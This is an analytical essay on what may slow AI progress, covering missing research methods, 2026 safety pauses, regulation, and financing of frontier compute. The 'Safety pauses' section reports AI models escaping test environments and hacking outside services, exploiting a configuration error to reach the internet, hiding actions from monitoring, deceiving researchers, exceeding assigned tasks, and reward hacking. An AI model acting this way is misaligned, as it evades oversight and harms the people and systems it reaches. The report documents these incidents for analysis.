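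Notes and summaries may not be able to preserve six months of experience. Patel describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undoing an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expects the problem to be worse outside programming, where people put less of what they know into words.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants a more radical solution. He and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones, "totally curable". Oak Lab is still working toward a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, so it has yet to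 demonstrate a cure at the scale of a frontier model.

### Knowing which problems matter

A good researcher also knows which problems are worth the effort. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a loosely related ability, which is finding the goal built into each game. Research questions have no built-in goal, and it can take years to learn whether a problem was a good choice.

AI's recent successes in mathematics mostly concern problems that mathematicians had already posed and considered important. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computing. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

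A better test might give a system only the papers published before a certain date, ask which open questions it would pursue, and compare its choices with the ones that later proved fruitful. The system must not have trained on anything later, so most current models could be tested only with very recent dates. ARC Prize is still exploring how to measure open-ended innovation, so there is no score for this ability comparable to the one for games. In an April 2026 paper, ARC Prize judged that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach".

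### The record of the claim

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, required a system to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although the models had become much larger. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Chollet (2024) wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

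The skeptics were right that something was missing. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so larger pretraining runs alone had not solved it. But the missing element, step-by-step reasoning, was an addition to existing language models. Researchers had found in 2022 that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and OpenAI, which was already selling language models, turned the idea into a product, o1, in 2024.

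The claim then changed. In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet said that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", and ARC Prize wrote the same year that AGI still needed new ideas. Neither statement conflicts with the scores of 2026, since nobody outside the companies knows whether Opus 5 and Astra contain a new idea. This is a weakness of the claim as a forecast, because no result can refute it if every useful addition is counted afterwards as the new method.

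Patel's predictions are more useful because he names a task and a date. Besides the 2032 estimate for learning on the job, he gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Two Anthropic researchers had expected reliable agents for this kind of work by the end of 2026. So far, the claim that current methods lack something essential has been fairly good for explaining why one method stalls but poor for predicting how long the stall will last.

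### What revenue can do about a missing idea

Revenue cannot guarantee that a developer will find a missing method, but it can pay for more attempts, and it helps most when those attempts pursue different ideas. If each independent line of research has a 1% chance per year of finding the method, twenty lines have an 18% chance of finding it in a given year, and a hundred have a 63% chance. If the hundred are all variants of one approach that works or fails as a whole, their combined chance is still 1%.

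The evidence on whether AI research is crowded into one method is mixed. Genewein and colleagues describe researchers "frantically working" on memory, continual learning and decision-making, often with frontier-scale models that few could afford without a large company behind them. But Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) found the leading developers "laser focused" on increasing RL compute, the method that was already producing gains.

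Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to prefer what works now. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers cited financial pressure as a reason for AI companies to release their best models. One start-up founder said the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that automation will spread first to fields where developers can assemble the data and make a profit. This evidence suggests that an approach with no product for five years would have a hard time competing for chips inside a company that sells AI. However, the interviews were about releasing models, not choosing research topics, and none of this proves that product work has delayed a particular discovery.

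Commercial incentives can also encourage work on the missing abilities. An assistant that learned a customer's business would be worth far more than one that forgets it, so developers have a strong reason to work on continual learning. Patel expects them to release an early, flawed version long before anyone matches human learning. Genewein and colleagues also think developers may pursue paradigm shifts more intensely if scaling reaches a limit. That would correct the crowding, but only after the old method had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and a new one would still take time to develop. Patel notes that DeepSeek's published recipe for training a reasoning model looks simple, yet getting from GPT-4 to o1 took two years of engineering and failed alternatives.

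He also thinks chips, electricity and the world economy cannot support the present growth in training compute beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would fall sharply. If so, a method that works only at large scale would be easiest to discover before 2030, while each year's revenue still pays for much larger experiments than the last.

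## Safety pauses and legal limits

A developer with enough chips, data and ideas may still decide that its next model isn't safe to train or release, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Progress can therefore also be limited by a lack of permission from the company's own managers or a regulator, which more chips or data cannot replace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks this will soon be the tightest limit. He wrote on 30 November that in the immediate term "the limiters on progress will be around monitorability and alignment", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, and alignment is how closely its behaviour matches what people intend.

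### What the two companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered RL for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring, but kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the company restarted that run on 28 August.

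On 20 September OpenAI paused again, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had patched the flaws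 that affected its production safeguards, but that neither had verified this.

During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

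Anthropic's first halt was narrower. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. It also paused some of its riskier RL environments while it built a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that a review had flagged problems, including reward hacking, in more than 10% of Anthropic's training exercises. By 31 August the external tests and most of the paused environments were running again, while the other environments still awaited human review or further changes.

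Two later delays are still in force in December. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes both. Customers can still use the current models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

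### Unreliable models, voluntary waits and the law

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, is the clearest case of a model that its developer could not make reliable enough in time. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A successor was on sale about seven weeks after the cancellation, so the problem delayed progress without capping it. Outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI fixed the behaviour and how far it settled for an improvement.

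Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. In practice, delays by choice and delays caused by unreliability overlap, because each developer decides for itself how much reliability is enough.

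No law or regulator imposed any of these delays. The European Union has the strongest relevant power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. That month, CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that EU regulators were in talks with both companies. But a withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

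American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and fines. Neither law requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. The federal government's cybersecurity tests are voluntary, and so is the White House accord in which several developers promised to police themselves.

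### What the delays cost in time

The ECI's trend of about 14 points a year works out at 0.27 points a week. If a delay stopped all progress while it lasted, its cost would be:

| Delay | Length | ECI points at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 |
| From GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release in October to GPT-6.2 Astra's | 17–47 days | 0.7–1.8 |
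| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 42 days | at least 1.6 |
| Anthropic's delay of Mythos, February to June | about 4 months | 4.7 |

The last row comes from a post by Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which says that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. It is the only delay in the table whose effect is larger than the margin of error of about 3.5 points around Claude Fable 5's score. The others would be too small to detect in the index even if the calculation were right.

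It probably overstates most of them. Anthropic has continued smaller research runs while pretraining is delayed, and these will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A delayed release need not slow research at all if the company's staff can use the model, although Anthropic also restricted internal use of one frontier model. The index also records the best model from any developer, and other developers may not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

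Some setbacks would outlast the pause. Researchers who move from pretraining to security are no longer improving the next model, and a delay to that model also delays the research that would have used it.

The lengths are uncertain too. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders have only Anthropic's figure for its length.

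Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a more detailed estimate using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might automate AI research. In that model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. At the index's usual pace, a delay of two or three days is about 0.1 points, a sixteenth of the figure in the table.

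A shorter delay can slow progress more if it recurs. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, with safety work exempt. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The pretraining delay happens once and leaves other research running, whereas the waiting period slows the feedback loop each time a better model appears. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on a model of systems that don't exist yet.

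### Revenue pays for safety and makes waiting expensive

A developer can buy part of what it needs before it can proceed. In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In November, it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also built restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

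Revenue paid the salaries of the people who did the safety work, but they were already on staff, so the immediate effect was less work on products and research. Money also helps more with security than with alignment. A company can buy separate clusters and pay people or run AI systems to look for software flaws. Nobody sells a reliable way to keep a model within its instructions, so revenue can only fund more attempts to find one, as with any other undiscovered method.

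A successful company also has more to lose by waiting. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on compute and infrastructure every six weeks. It doesn't waste all of that during a training delay, because it still serves customers and runs smaller experiments. A company short of chips may put the idle ones to other use. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Holding back a finished model has no such benefit, and customers who want something better can go to a rival.

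Both companies acknowledge that safety pauses are costly. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei has written of "costly delays" to release and internal use. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders since its stock-market listing on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the pretraining delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

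### The argument over a joint slowdown

Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waits six weeks alone could lose a lot of ground. If they all wait, none of them loses ground to the others. This is the main commercial argument for coordination, and it gets stronger as the revenue at stake grows.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that makes progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors.

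The law could control the overall pace of AI progress by capping the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking new models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second option because it gives developers a reason to work on safety. A cap would slow careful and careless developers equally.

Lifland prefers the cap. He supports the waiting period but estimates that even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so those two months could use up between a sixth and a third of it. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China raced ahead, he would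 resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

OpenAI wants shared standards instead, with capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. It would measure capability partly by a model's perplexity, or prediction error. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because so much progress now comes from training after pretraining.

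Opponents doubt that a joint slowdown is needed, or that governments should run one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the whole industry didn't have to slow down, and said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without a joint agreement, but Altman and Brockman complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

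Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who controls the officials. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposal partly addresses the first objection because it would require decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process. Lifland still expects disputes over these judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would rather trust the government than let companies judge their own risks.

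The US administration has so far sided with the opponents. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Democrats won a House majority in November, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had called AI regulation a top priority. A federal speed limit would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

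## What frontier development costs and who finances it

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute bill ran at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold annually, while OpenAI's has been growing about threefold from a higher base. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If Anthropic's bill kept quadrupling every year, it would reach an annual rate of about $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028.

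These totals include the cost of serving customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 that imply operating costs of about $17 billion. Of this, $8.95 billion went to compute and infrastructure, $3.2 billion to sales, marketing and partner fees, and the remaining $4.8 billion to salaries, data and everything else. By the Tom's Hardware estimate, at least $5.9 billion of the compute spending went to training, research and internal use. Developing new models therefore cost Anthropic roughly $6–11 billion in six months, depending on how much of the $4.8 billion one counts.

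Much of the cost comes before a model earns anything. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have more than ten in 2027. Ten extra gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, which someone has to provide years before customers pay it back.

### What each provider of money expects

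Shareholders give a company money in exchange for part of it. They have no right to repayment, so they gain only if the company becomes more valuable or pays dividends. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus and still had $131 billion. Its stock-market listing in November raised another $79.4 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Anthropic sold about 5% of the company in the listing at $83 a share, which valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

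The listing's proceeds would pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but only about ten months if spending kept growing fourfold a year.

Some lenders also want a share of the gains, so they use convertible notes, which are loans they can swap for shares. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June and can draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic. This produced most of a $72.4 billion charge in the first half of 2026, although no cash left the company. Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks, which expect only interest and repayment.

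Suppliers have a different motive, because they get some of the money back as sales. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and together they have promised up to $35 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. Both also earn fees from selling Claude to their cloud customers.

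A developer can also lease hardware instead of paying for it up front. The owner of the chips or building pays for them and recovers the cost through rent. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion in December. Lenders may still doubt that a young company can pay rent for five or ten years, so a supplier sometimes guarantees the payments.

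The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division can pay for development with profits from advertising and other businesses. A parent can wait longer for returns than most lenders, and if a model disappoints, it can use the chips to rank posts or rent out the computing capacity. But investment is outgrowing even these profits. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In October, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion.

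### How Anthropic financed a buildout before it had the revenue

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Lenders committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

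The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company created solely for this deal borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far more than the cost of the equipment delivered so far.

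Epoch AI gives these terms for the three parts of the loan, known as tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repaid | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the racks sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all the proceeds, and Broadcom would pay them the other $18 billion they were owed. The B lenders would get nothing, which is why they charge more.

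The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The $3.2 billion loan there still carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of delays and to limits on Google's guarantee.

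Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Later events support this for Anthropic. In October, Broadcom announced a second chip-leasing deal, worth $63 billion. Investors then ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its IPO, despite a fall in technology stocks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

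The case study is weaker evidence about lenders' confidence in AI companies, because only the B tranche, about 9% of the debt, had no support from a supplier. Lenders' willingness to fund the rest mainly shows that they trust Broadcom and Google. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it would guarantee about $600 billion. Nobody knows whether lenders would value a guarantee of that size as highly as one of $30 billion.

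Anthropic is also an unusually favourable example, because no company of its size had ever grown so fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, but it planned to spend twice that on compute alone in 2026. Its revenue has grown since, but a company that spends so much more than it earns depends on investors to keep covering the difference.

### Why the money might stop

Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop the buildout. An increase of three percentage points on the two chip-leasing deals, which total $98 billion, would add about $2.9 billion a year in interest. That is about 7% of Anthropic's annualised compute bill, so compute would become more expensive but remain affordable. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend because they no longer believe that AI companies will earn enough.

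Critics point to "circular deals", in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. Customers do use the chips bought in such deals, but a supplier's sales overstate independent demand if its own money pays for them. Supplier investment can fund only part of Anthropic's spending. If Google and Amazon invest everything they have promised, their equity will equal 38% and 30%, respectively, of the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend with them. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

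The arrangement also concentrates losses in a downturn. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay its rent just as used chips lost much of their value. Broadcom and Google would then have to honour their guarantees while selling fewer chips, and Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value too. Such guarantees therefore protect lenders better against trouble at one customer than against trouble across the industry.

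Estimates of Anthropic's future spending commitments vary. Reuters put them at at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the computing capacity, while MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion of potential spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the two estimates count different things and that the public prospectus omits the company's own total.

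Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these commitments. The revenue needed may be lower. Spread evenly over ten years, the Reuters total comes to $52 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already running at $67 billion a year. But the payments will probably bunch up as new capacity arrives, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff and partners. Its quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from about 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

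Dario Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a developer has to order compute years ahead, and that if its revenue grows fivefold in a year instead of the tenfold it planned for, "then you go bankrupt". For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue might expect $100 billion the next year and commit $60 billion of it to compute. If revenue reached only $50 billion, the company would owe $10 billion more for compute than it had earned, and it could not easily cancel the order.

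### Waiting for returns before the next step

Investors can reduce this risk by paying for one step at a time. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they would rather fund a tenfold increase in compute, see whether the resulting products earn money, and then decide on the next tenfold increase than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. The trouble is that each larger step takes longer to build:

| Investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Typical wait |
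|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | purchased chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait, so investors learn the results later and the next step is delayed. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated 2035 after accounting for the longer waits.

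It acknowledged that the effect could be half as large and that developers can sometimes build much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Better forecasts of what a new model will earn would also let investors commit earlier.

So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, whereas Epoch AI had estimated 2.2-fold growth between mid-2024 and mid-2025. One reason may be that guarantees let lenders commit money before they see returns. A lender with Broadcom's guarantee needs less evidence that Anthropic's next model will sell. But Broadcom and Google take on the risk, and they may want to see returns before they guarantee a much larger amount. The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted could therefore still come later, if these suppliers hold back further guarantees.

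### When AI investment outgrows the economy

The leading developers cannot keep outgrowing the industry indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the industry's.

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US output and nearly 1% of the world's. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. If total AI investment grew at that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, and US output grew 5% a year including inflation, the totals would be:

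| Year | AI investment | US output | AI investment as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $33.3 trillion | 3.0% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | $35.0 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | $36.8 trillion | 7.9% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | $38.6 trillion | 12.7% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | $40.5 trillion | 20.6% |

At 70% annual growth, the share passes 5% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. At 35%, it passes 10% in 2031. Even 70% may not be enough for the leading developers, because Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the world's AI compute, investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. If investment doubled every year from 2026, the share would pass 10% in 2028.

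US output is only a rough comparison, since much of the investment and many of the customers are in other countries. Investment also doesn't have to stop at any particular percentage. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the share would rise more slowly and companies could afford more. Without such growth, investment on the scale of the bottom rows would mean moving a large part of the economy's workers and materials into data centres within a few years. Epoch AI judges that the growth in compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

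Some forecasters conclude that either AGI or a marked slowdown will come around 2030, for much the same reasons that Patel expects slower progress after 2030. Progress can continue or accelerate if AI can do much of its own research or earn trillions of dollars by then. Otherwise, investment and hiring can no longer grow at the old rate.

If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows about 240-fold in two and a half years. If each grows by 50% a year, the same gain takes almost seven years.

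Outcomes between AGI and a slowdown are also possible. AI could automate enough office work to pay for several more years of growth without being able to run its own research. A slowdown could also be gradual. Suppose new installations of AI compute have been growing 2.7-fold a year, as they did in 2025, and spending then stays flat while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If no chips wore out, the installed total would still grow by 82% in the first year, 59% in the second and 48% in the third.

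### How much later new capabilities would arrive

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two steps. More training compute lengthens the time horizon directly, and more experimental compute leads to better algorithms, which lengthen it further. If a developer divides its compute between the two in fixed proportions, the result is:

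growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, which they estimate at about 0.45. The return to research, r, is measured with experimental compute as the only research effort, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. Growth rates are logarithmic, so doubling compute every year counts as half the growth of quadrupling it. With these values, fourfold annual growth in compute doubles the time horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven-month trend from 2019 to 2025. Twofold growth doubles it every 13.6 months. In the second year of flat spending described above, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

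Whitfill and colleagues projected compute using OpenAI's September 2025 forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the delay grows to seven years, because models reach the stricter standard later and more of the remaining progress takes place after compute growth has slowed.

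The evidence for the direct effect of compute comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with similar methods at several sizes. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute, with signs of diminishing returns at the highest levels of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for these diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model made less difference. With researchers included, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

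METR's own paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a smaller effect, with limits on compute slowing the trend "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms partly compensating. It also expects substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only more compute can speed up the search for better algorithms. If automated researchers can replace many experiments, the delays estimated by Whitfill and colleagues are too long. The earlier estimates of whether labour can substitute for experiments differ too much to settle this.

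Some of the milestones may also come before funding slows. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, and a working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings longer. At seven months per doubling, a one-month time horizon would arrive around March 2028, when the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast would have only just begun. That date is rough because METR's measurements are unreliable for tasks that long. Still, a funding slowdown in 2028 would mostly delay later milestones, such as reliable work on month-long tasks.

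An earlier loss of confidence among investors could do more damage, but the chips would remain. If a developer went bankrupt, its lenders would try to lease out the racks, probably at a lower price. A rival with profits from other businesses, such as Google, could then buy cheap compute and carry on. The surviving independent developers would be under pressure to show profits, and cutting research is one of the quickest ways to do that because it saves money before it reduces revenue.

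## How much revenue reaches research

A developer that pays for research out of its own sales is less vulnerable if investors become nervous. But those sales must first cover the cost of serving customers, payments to the cloud companies that resell its models, and sales and office expenses. Outsiders could only estimate how much Anthropic had left for research until 26 October, when the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public. An amended version with third-quarter results followed a week later. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so its figures still come from leaks and press reports.

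### What the two companies have earned

Press reports use "revenue" for several different figures. Booked revenue is what a company records for a period that has ended. A run rate scales up a recent month to a full year, and a forecast is what the company expects to earn. This table gives booked revenue and the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, in billions of dollars:

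| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.55 | not public | not public |
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | 3.70 | −8.78 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | 13.07 | −20.92 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | not public | not public |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 0.97 | about 6.7 | −10.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | about 10 | −10.9 |

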